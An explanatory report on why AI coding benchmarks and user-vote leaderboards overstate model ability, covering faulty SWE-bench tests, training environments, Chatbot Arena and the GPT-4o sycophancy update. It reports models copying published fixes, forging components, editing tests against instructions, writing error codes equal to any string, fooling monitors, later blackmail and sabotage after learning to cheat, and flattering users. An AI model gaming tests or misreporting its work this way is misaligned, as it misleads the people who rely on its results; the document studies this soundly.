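Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests can miss wrong solutions. For about 69 tasks, or 9.4% of the benchmark, OpenAI's engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests" as the main fault. In one task, the agent has to add a cache, a temporary store of data, to a program called Flipt. The tests cover only what happens when the cache goes wrong, so a cache that never stores or returns anything passes.

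A model can also guess an unstated detail. Many programmers would choose the same name or error message, and a model trained on a lot of their code will often produce it too. Aggarwal and Hu found that the 30 best submissions to Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks on average, compared with 88% of the others. Four tasks that their judges flagged had tests that looked too strict, but nearly all the top submissions passed them.

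Remembering the original fix helps in the same way, and some agents looked it up. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one leading model copied the original solutions from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks, and the other 114 were worth 15.6 points. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the logs of past changes to the code.

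Blocking one way of cheating can lead agents to find another. Without internet access, Gemini, Claude Opus 5 and Inkling sometimes forged software components that they couldn't download. The forgeries passed when the tests ran in the agent's own workspace but failed when Dan and colleagues applied the patch to a clean copy of the project. This was reward hacking, and better tests wouldn't have prevented it, because the problem was where the tests ran.

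### Would anyone accept the patch?

Maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, look for more than passing tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who had written them. About half of the patches that had passed the tests would not have been merged, even after METR adjusted for how strict the maintainers were.

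The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and approved only 68%, although their projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divides each model's result by 0.68, so a model whose patches maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 points below the test scores.

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which was more common with GPT-5 than with the Claude models. The maintainers' scores seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR calls this evidence weak, and the difference shrinks when the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time.

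Each model had only one attempt, which put it at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise their work after a review. But the maintainers made the comparison easier for the models by ignoring the usual requirement that a patch come with its own tests. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be smaller now.

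One of METR's results seems to contradict the audits. The maintainers in its study also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a patch worth merging for only one task. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests on flagged tasks in Verified, and 61% of 2,186 failed patches then passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because 29% of failed patches also passed when the model was forced to loosen the tests on sound tasks. The two studies also apply different standards. Maintainers would reject a patch that does everything the bug report asks if the code is too untidy, whether or not the tests are fair.

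### How much the models improved

The newest models solve almost all of SWE-Bench Pro once its broken tasks are repaired or removed. Dan and colleagues, some of whom work at Scale AI, removed 89 tasks and repaired 391. Many of the repairs changed only how the tests run. When a test required something missing from the instructions, they usually added it to the instructions rather than changing the test. A second engineer who had not seen the original instructions then had to solve the task from the new ones. They also blocked agents from accessing the internet. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the remaining 642 tasks, failing four.

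One repaired task asks for a list of the applications installed on a Mac. The old instructions led agents to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had passed the task before the instructions said to remove ".app", and all five that tried it afterwards solved it. Failures like this had made the models look worse than they were.

The repairs can't rule out memorisation, because the original fixes are public and older than the models. Private code would be a better check, and in 2025 the models did much worse on it. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 15.7% of the tasks from startups' private code, while Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%. Contamination could explain part of the gap, but so could harder code, and nobody has separated the two effects.

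Newly written tasks avoid the problem of published answers. Datacurve made 113 of them for its DeepSWE benchmark. Epoch AI explains that Datacurve never submitted the solutions to the original projects, and that hand-written programs check what the software does, not how the agent wrote it. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports Datacurve's comparison of 30 tasks each from DeepSWE and SWE-Bench Pro, in which a language model judged which patches were correct. SWE-Bench Pro's tests rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. Datacurve has an interest in this result, but the 24% figure fits what the independent audits found.

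These are recent scores, in per cent. Dan and colleagues ran the first two tests, including a "Hard" set of 51 tasks that several model families had failed. The last two columns are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Pro V2 | Pro V2 Hard | DeepSWE v1.1 | FrontierCode 1.1 Main |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4 | 98.0 | 73.7 | 53.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 99.1 | 92.2 | 67.4 | 50.9 |
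| GPT-6 Astra | 96.9 | 90.2 | 74.1 | 53.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5 | 82.4 | 72.7 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.9 | 58.8 | 73.8 | 43.6 |

DeepSWE tasks have shorter instructions than SWE-Bench Pro tasks and need about five times as much code. Models that solve around 70% of them have a skill that memorised fixes can't explain. Because the tasks are so much larger, the drop from 99% to 74% doesn't measure memorisation.

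The table also suggests that a model's rank depends on what the tests specify. Gemini 3.8 Flash is level with the leaders on DeepSWE but about 10 points behind them on FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition. Anthropic says FrontierCode tests whether a model can solve difficult tasks while meeting the standards of high-quality production code, which is close to what METR's maintainers judged.

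### What developers report now

By late 2026, neither version of SWE-bench appeared in the two leading American developers' main results tables. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI reported DeepSWE, FrontierCode, Terminal-Bench 4.0 (a test of command-line work), and its own private set of database migration tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, from November, lists FrontierCode 2.0 and FrontierSWE v2.

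Dan and colleagues still consider the repaired benchmark useful as a regression test. It also distinguishes among smaller and cheaper models, since the systems they tested scored as low as 87.2%. Developers now use the same kind of task to train models.

Developers can also tune for the new tests. OpenAI ran Astra on FrontierCode with an instruction to avoid unnecessary complexity, follow the project's conventions and aim for "clean, mergeable code". OpenAI says the instruction resembles one in its coding product and that it didn't optimise the wording for the test. The instruction is a sensible way to tell a model what reviewers want, but OpenAI gives no score without it, so readers can't tell how much it helped. FrontierCode is also changing quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50.9% on the main part of version 1.1 and 32.4% on version 2.0, so comparisons between launches depend on which version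 each developer used.

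## Training environments built like coding benchmarks

Developers can turn coding benchmark tasks into training environments with very little change. A training environment is a task with tools and an automatic grader. Each SWE-bench task already has a bug report, a copy of the code, tools for editing and running it, and tests that grade the result. Developers only record the grade when they use the task as a benchmark, but in reinforcement learning they use it as a reward to update the model.

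Faulty tests do more harm in training than in evaluation. In evaluation, the SWE-Bench Pro tests that accept a cache that never stores anything only make a score slightly too high. If the same tests supplied the reward, the model would learn to write caches like this and might then write them for users.

### What the labs are buying

In early 2026, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build these environments or work at AI labs, for an Epoch AI newsletter. Their examples include an imitation of Airbnb, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city, and an imitation of Excel, where it has to build a pivot table. An imitation spreadsheet can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment usually contains one.

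An employee of one supplier roughly estimated that requests for training environments are 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. Suppliers don't always know how customers use the environments they buy. Some labs use them to collect a model's successful attempts for supervised fine-tuning, which needs only one good attempt per task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different grades.

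Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, though a complex software task occasionally costs $20,000. The imitation websites cost extra, at about $20,000 for an ordinary one and perhaps $300,000 for a faithful copy of Slack. Mechanize, which builds environments, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so training on a faulty $200 task can waste twelve times its price. Barber and Denain also cite a news report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At $2,000 each, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks, a thousand times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

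The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in a training environment. To earn reward without solving the task, a model might search the web for a published solution or look through later versions of the project, as some agents did on SWE-Bench Pro. One interviewee said that "high reward must mean the task was actually solved". Another said that reaching that standard takes many rounds of checking and repair.

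A grader that nobody can cheat may still reward mediocre work. One researcher pointed out that many programs can pass the same unit tests, some better engineered than others. The tests reward them all equally, so training on them doesn't favour code that a project's maintainers would want to merge. Demand is also growing for office tasks such as filing expense reports, which one supplier attributed to the labs' preference for work that is both valuable and quantifiable. Training environments may therefore drift towards what is easiest to grade, as benchmarks do.

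### One round of training, worked through

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek published in 2024, is a common way to turn these grades into changes in a model. DAPO is a modified version of it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. The result is the attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

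Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation. The algorithm makes the steps in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts to fix a bug. Two pass the tests and receive a reward of 1 each, and the other six fail and receive 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.58.

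Suppose only one of the two passing attempts fixed the bug. The other made the program exit before the tests could run, and the grader counted this as a pass. Both attempts get +1.73, so training reinforces the trick as strongly as the fix. With a correct grader, the fix would have received +2.65 and the trick −0.38. The faulty grader therefore also weakens the reinforcement of the fix by about a third.

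These are the advantages for other numbers of passes:

| Passes out of eight | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The DAPO team discards such groups and samples replacements. The table also suggests that faulty graders are most dangerous on tasks too hard for the model to solve honestly. If the only attempt that passes is a trick, it gets the full advantage of +2.65, which would be smaller if honest attempts had also passed.

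Suppliers therefore have to match each task's difficulty to the model. Several people told Barber and Denain they wanted a pass rate of at least 2% to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. At a pass rate of 2%, eight attempts have a 15% chance of including a success, while 64 attempts have a 73% chance. A pass rate of zero might also mean the task is impossible, unless a person has solved it without seeing the answer.

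One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. At that rate, 94% of groups of eight attempts still contain both passes and failures, so the model could keep learning from the task. The likely reason to drop it is that the same computing power would achieve more on a harder task. A benchmark task with a 70% pass rate would still be useful for comparing models, so labs probably use up training tasks faster than benchmark tasks.

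### Tests that contradict the instructions

A model rewarded in training for passing tests might keep trying to pass them when the user wants something else. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often this happens by having a language model alter tests so that passing them conflicted with what the user wanted. The tests came from 349 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems.

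In the "one-off" version of each task, one test requires a wrong answer. For example, a function that should count certain integers between 10 and 20 and return 2 has to return 3 to pass the altered test. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a contradictory one is added, so the same call would have to return both 2 and 3. The model's standard instructions were not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if it found one that was wrong. A model could pass only by disregarding the specification, so the ideal score is 0%.

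GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks. It passed 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 50% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 49% for OpenAI's o3. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated more than Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rarely cheated successfully. Models cheated much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions.

The Claude models mostly edited the tests, despite being told not to. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks. One Django test required the same error code to equal two different strings, so GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any string. In another case, Sonnet 3.7 had the program count how many times the test called it and give a different answer the second time.

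The conflicting tasks are better evidence of cheating than the one-off tasks, because it's harder to find an innocent reason for an error code that equals everything. In a one-off task, a programmer who sees a test that expects 3 might reasonably treat it as a correction to the written description, since real SWE-bench tests often require details that the bug report leaves out. Changing the code to return 3 still disobeyed the instruction to stop, but the model could have guessed wrongly what the user wanted.

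Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the contest problems. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting problems under looser instructions and on 1% under the strictest, while o3's rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The effect was smaller on the SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%.

Zhong and colleagues had more success when they let agents end the task by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though it had much less effect on Opus 4.1. Much of the cheating by the OpenAI models therefore seems to have happened because the set-up kept prompting them for another submission. Ordinary training environments don't offer the option of asking for help. Under GRPO, an attempt that correctly reports a broken test gets the same −0.58 as one that fails, much as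 right-or-wrong benchmarks treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer.

Developers can also restrict access to the tests. Hiding them reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that drop and stopped models from editing them, though models could still write code that recognised a particular test. Letting agents retry after a failure raised the average pass rate on the solvable tasks from 80% to 83% and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%.

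Using another model to catch the cheating is less reliable on large projects. Claude monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheating on the contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks. One task was to stop using an outdated database setting, but the altered test required the program to prefer it. Opus 4.1 followed the test, explaining that this preserved backward compatibility, and the monitor accepted the explanation.

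All these figures come from 2025 models. In early 2026, Barber and Denain reported that models had become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year, but that it was still a top concern for environment builders. The agents that forged missing software components on SWE-Bench Pro in 2026 included much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.

### When cheating spreads

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat by exploiting graders in coding environments also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their developers' aims, although nobody had trained them to do these things (described in *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces a much wider range of it.

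Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3, Meta's open 70-billion-parameter model. They built a training environment from 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests, following the design of ImpossibleBench, and trained the model on it with GRPO. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. By the end of training, the models that learned to cheat did so on nearly every problem.

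The researchers then tested the models in situations unrelated to coding. In one, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that it will gain influence if another human manager is caught breaking the rules, and it can fabricate the evidence. In another, it can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect misaligned AI. Misbehaviour across the tests rose as the models learned to cheat, but did not rise in models that never learned to. Because the instructions pointed out the tricks, the experiment shows what learning to cheat can lead to, but not how often ordinary training would produce the same result.

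When Jose and Stastny fixed the holes in the grader, the model couldn't learn the tricks and ended up less misaligned. This is the most straightforward remedy, but it depends on finding the holes before the model learns to exploit them.

The other remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable. In one version, the model is told that the only goal is to pass the tests and that reward hacking counts as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learns to cheat, but because it is following instructions when it does, it is less likely to learn to break rules in general. Anthropic found this the most reliable of the remedies it tried. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, it reduced misbehaviour to about the level of models that had never cheated.

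Another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from the prompts, so they may not work on every model. *Shallow Beliefs* also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it became more misaligned than it did without the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without the documents.

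A developer who had only asked the model for its opinion of reward hacking would have thought the documents had worked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) similarly warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts.

### Do these environments explain why models score better than they work?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, has proposed that people can distort training too, by choosing environments with evals in mind. He said this in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard evals but could still introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

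He suggests that researchers want good scores when a model is released, ask what training would help, and build environments inspired by the evals. He thinks they often do this inadvertently. Patel summarised the idea as "the real reward hacking is the human researchers". If models also generalise poorly from what they practise, their scores will rise faster than their usefulness.

Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other does very well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first.

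The hypothesis needs both of its parts. If practice on competition problems made models better programmers in general, it wouldn't matter that the practice was inspired by evals. Patel pointed out a possible remedy for each part, either training models on a wider range of tasks or finding a way for them to learn more general skills from each task.

Some evidence suggests that evals inspire training environments. Barber and Denain note that Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. One researcher told them that the best people to write training tasks are probably those who create widely used benchmarks. But the labs don't publish lists of their environments, so outsiders can't tell how common this is.

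Epoch AI has tested the other half of the claim, that scores exceed usefulness. It gives models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing a graphic or planning a research project, and people grade the results by the standards they apply to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average. The two models also had similar scores on Epoch's benchmark index, at 164 and 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

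In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the next versions no longer matched, with GPT-6.2 Astra averaging 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 scoring 17 points higher. The two were roughly tied on the benchmark index, so an employer choosing between these leaders by index score would have missed a large difference. None of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for employees.

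The cause of the 17-point difference is unclear. OpenAI may have aimed more of its training at popular benchmarks, or Anthropic may have trained on more tasks that resemble Epoch's work. The test is also small. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count 11 tasks in the October version, so a model that completely failed two of them would lose 18 points.

Hong and colleagues say training to the benchmark is one of several reasons why scores overstate how useful models are. Another is that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade. In the October test, models did better on clearly defined coding and data analysis than on tasks that needed judgement. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment with an output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

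METR's latest measurements are evidence against the strongest version of Sutskever's hypothesis, that models have mostly learned to do well on familiar evals. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons double about every 3.6 months and reach up to 27 hours on a set of new, harder tasks. Models couldn't have learned the answers to these tasks from environments copied from older benchmarks, so their skills must carry over to some extent.

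METR's time horizon estimates are less certain than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

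The long horizons also apply to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models still improved, since METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

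Models can succeed half the time on METR's 27-hour tasks, but records of everyday work show agents completing fewer than half of much shorter tasks unaided. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The METR and OpenAI measures differ in more than their tasks, because a researcher may step in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded.

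In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its own work. The benchmark estimate is extrapolated from Epoch's index, so the exact ratio deserves little weight. Naam again attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring easily graded tasks, an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone training for the test.

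*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI figures in which agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Coding has the most training environments and the best-known benchmarks, so the low success rate on complex code fits Sutskever's view that practice on benchmark-like problems carries over poorly. This code could also be unusually difficult.

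Reinforcement learning needs a grader, so models would probably improve fastest on checkable work even if nobody looked at a benchmark. Progress on a checkable task that labs have little reason to train for would help separate this explanation from Sutskever's. The strategy video game *Slay the Spire* is close to such a task. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat it to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. If no lab trained on the game, which outsiders can't confirm, the gains extend well beyond the evals that developers advertise. The slower progress on judgement would then be due more to missing graders than to developers' attention to benchmarks.

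## User votes as the target: Chatbot Arena and the GPT-4o update

There are few automatic graders for work that calls for judgement, but developers can ask users which answer they prefer. A vote needs no reference answer or rubric, and people will cast millions of them for free. Relying on user feedback caused trouble for Meta and OpenAI in April 2025. Meta advertised a high score from user votes for an unreleased version of its model, and OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that it had trained partly on users' reactions.

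### How votes become a rating

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models. The visitor then votes that the first answer is better, the second is better, they tie, or both are bad (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

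Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating R and predicts that

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead about 91%. A computer searches for the ratings that best fit all the recorded votes, so two models that were never paired can still be compared if they share an opponent or a chain of shared opponents connects them. In its analysis of Arena data, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) counts a tie as half a win for each model and leaves out the "both are bad" votes.

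Under this rule, a good answer is one the person asking prefers to the alternative. If both answers are wrong, the more appealing one can win. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that such votes mainly reward perceived helpfulness and do little to enforce correctness, honesty and safety.

The test also depends on who uses the site. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) describes a sample of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, so users could not compare summaries of a long contract.

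### The Llama 4 that voters met

When Meta released its open model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), but people who downloaded Maverick got a different version.

Arena's organisers published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, in which its answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoji. With style control, a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, the experimental version dropped to fifth place. The organisers then tested the standard version, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder points out that many of the models had similar scores, so the 30-place gap between the versions may exaggerate the difference in quality.

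The organisers said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model for human preference. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The report adds that Meta's submission wasn't explicitly against the rules.

Meta's head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. But a developer can learn that voters like long answers with emoji without seeing leaked questions. The votes may well have fairly measured how much people liked the experimental version. They misled readers because Meta used them to promote a model that answered differently.

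### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena in the month before the Llama 4 launch, and that Google tested ten between January and March. Developers could see each variant's score and didn't have to publish the scores of those they rejected. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and they began investigating after Cohere's own submission seemed to receive too few votes.

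If all 27 variants are equally good, the one with the highest random error wins, and its score is expected to overstate its true rating by about 2.0 standard errors. The expected excess is 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for 50, so the first few variants bring most of the benefit.

The number of votes determines how large this is in rating points. If a model meets opponents of about its own strength, each vote is like a coin toss, and after n votes the standard error is roughly 347/√n points:

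| Votes for each variant | Standard error | Expected excess for the best of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 points | 22 points |
| 2,000 | 8 points | 16 points |
| 3,000 | 6 points | 13 points |

A 22-point excess raises a model's predicted chance of winning from 50% to 53%. This small difference can move a model past several close competitors. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, to Arena twice without telling the organisers. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them.

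LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the two scores didn't conflict, because their margins of error overlapped. The margins were about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 11, so two copies of one model would differ by 12 points on average. But this kind of random variation also helps a developer who can submit several variants and publish one score.

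The two sides also disagreed about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues simulated a developer with 20 variants and found a gain of about 50 points, down from about 100 in an earlier version of the paper. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's organisers, objected that the earlier result depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the scores varied. LMArena estimated the gain at 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes. The coin-toss calculation gives 14 for the same case, and including ties would bring it slightly closer to LMArena's estimate.

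Much of the disagreement is about whether to count real differences between variants. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each score has a standard error of 11. The highest score should be about 46 points above the average variant's rating. About 35 of those points are real and 11 are luck, according to the formula for regressional Goodhart effects. The organisers' estimate counts only the luck, and they argue that helping developers find their best model "is part of a benchmark's job".

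Singh and colleagues' second experiment suggests how large the real differences can be. They submitted two versions of Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. One scored 1097 and the other 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Some of that gap is probably luck too, but the rest is a real difference in how much Arena's voters liked the two versions. That difference might not matter to a company that wants a model to process invoices.

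New votes gradually reduce the effect of luck on a variant's score. If the best of 27 variants had 2,000 votes before release and gets another 2,000 afterwards, the expected amount by which luck inflates its score falls from about 16 points to 8. More votes don't correct for a developer choosing the variant that best suits Arena's voters, and they couldn't have helped with Llama 4, where the public got a different model from the one on Arena.

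### Learning from the voters' questions

Each variant a developer tests privately also collects prompts from real users, so testing more variants gives the developer more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) received 29.7% between them. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of contests, compared with at most 3.3% for any model from Reka, a small startup.

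LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that large labs often have several of them. It also complained that an early figure of 8.8% for open models left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. With those included, the figure is 40.9% by LMArena's count and 38.6% as implied by the published paper, so this part of the dispute was mostly about what counts as "open".

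Access to past prompts is useful because people ask similar things each month. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. Arena is still harder to memorise than a fixed benchmark.

To measure how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times. They changed only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, with GPT-4o judging their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B:

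| Share of Arena data | Wins on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled a model's win rate, but its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell slightly. "The Leaderboard Illusion" interprets this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. The drop is small, though, and MMLU's multiple-choice questions don't measure conversational ability. Training on real users' questions might have made the model's answers more useful to those users.

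LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and no human votes, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much on Arena itself. ArenaHard's ranking of existing models has a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but that may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. The experiment is good evidence that the data helps with Arena-style prompts, but a poor basis for estimating how many rating points it would add.

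### What Arena changed

The organisers' policy of March 2024 said that developers could test unreleased models anonymously, receive the ratings privately and get samples of up to 20% of the votes. Singh and colleagues nevertheless called private testing an "unstated policy". In their reply, the organisers promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the old wording had left this unclear.

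Arena's current rules, in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, directly address the Llama 4 problem. A developer who wants to launch a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can be retested. Arena marks scores based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes arrive.

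Developers may still test multiple variants, with no fixed limit. Singh and colleagues had suggested allowing about three at a time and publishing every score. Arena still shares the results of anonymous tests privately. A reader who sees a new model at the top therefore can't tell whether it was the developer's only candidate or the best of 30, although the preliminary label gives some warning.

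Some of the rules are also stricter than they were in April 2026. That month's version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* said that a developer could choose a system prompt (standing instructions) for a public model's test. The current version does not mention this option.

Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a rating based on old questions, while newer models face different ones. For example, the share of prompts in Russian grew from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but was retired early would be underrated. Readers can use the list to identify these ratings, but it doesn't update them.

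### Thumbs-up as a reward

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, some of whom asked it for personal advice.

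OpenAI trains its models with several rewards, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For the GPT-4o update, it added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This seems reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The new reward also weakened the influence of the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy.

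The effect is easy to reproduce with invented numbers. Suppose a user wants to spend their savings on a bad business idea. A frank reply gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from a reward that predicts thumbs-up. A flattering reply gets 0.6 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs-up, the totals are

$$\text{frank: } 0.8(1-w) + 0.4w \qquad \text{flattering: } 0.6(1-w) + 0.9w$$

With a weight of 0.2, the frank reply scores 0.72 and the flattering reply scores 0.66. Raising the weight to 0.4 changes those scores to 0.64 and 0.72, so training now makes flattery more likely, even though the frank reply's lead on the main reward is unchanged.

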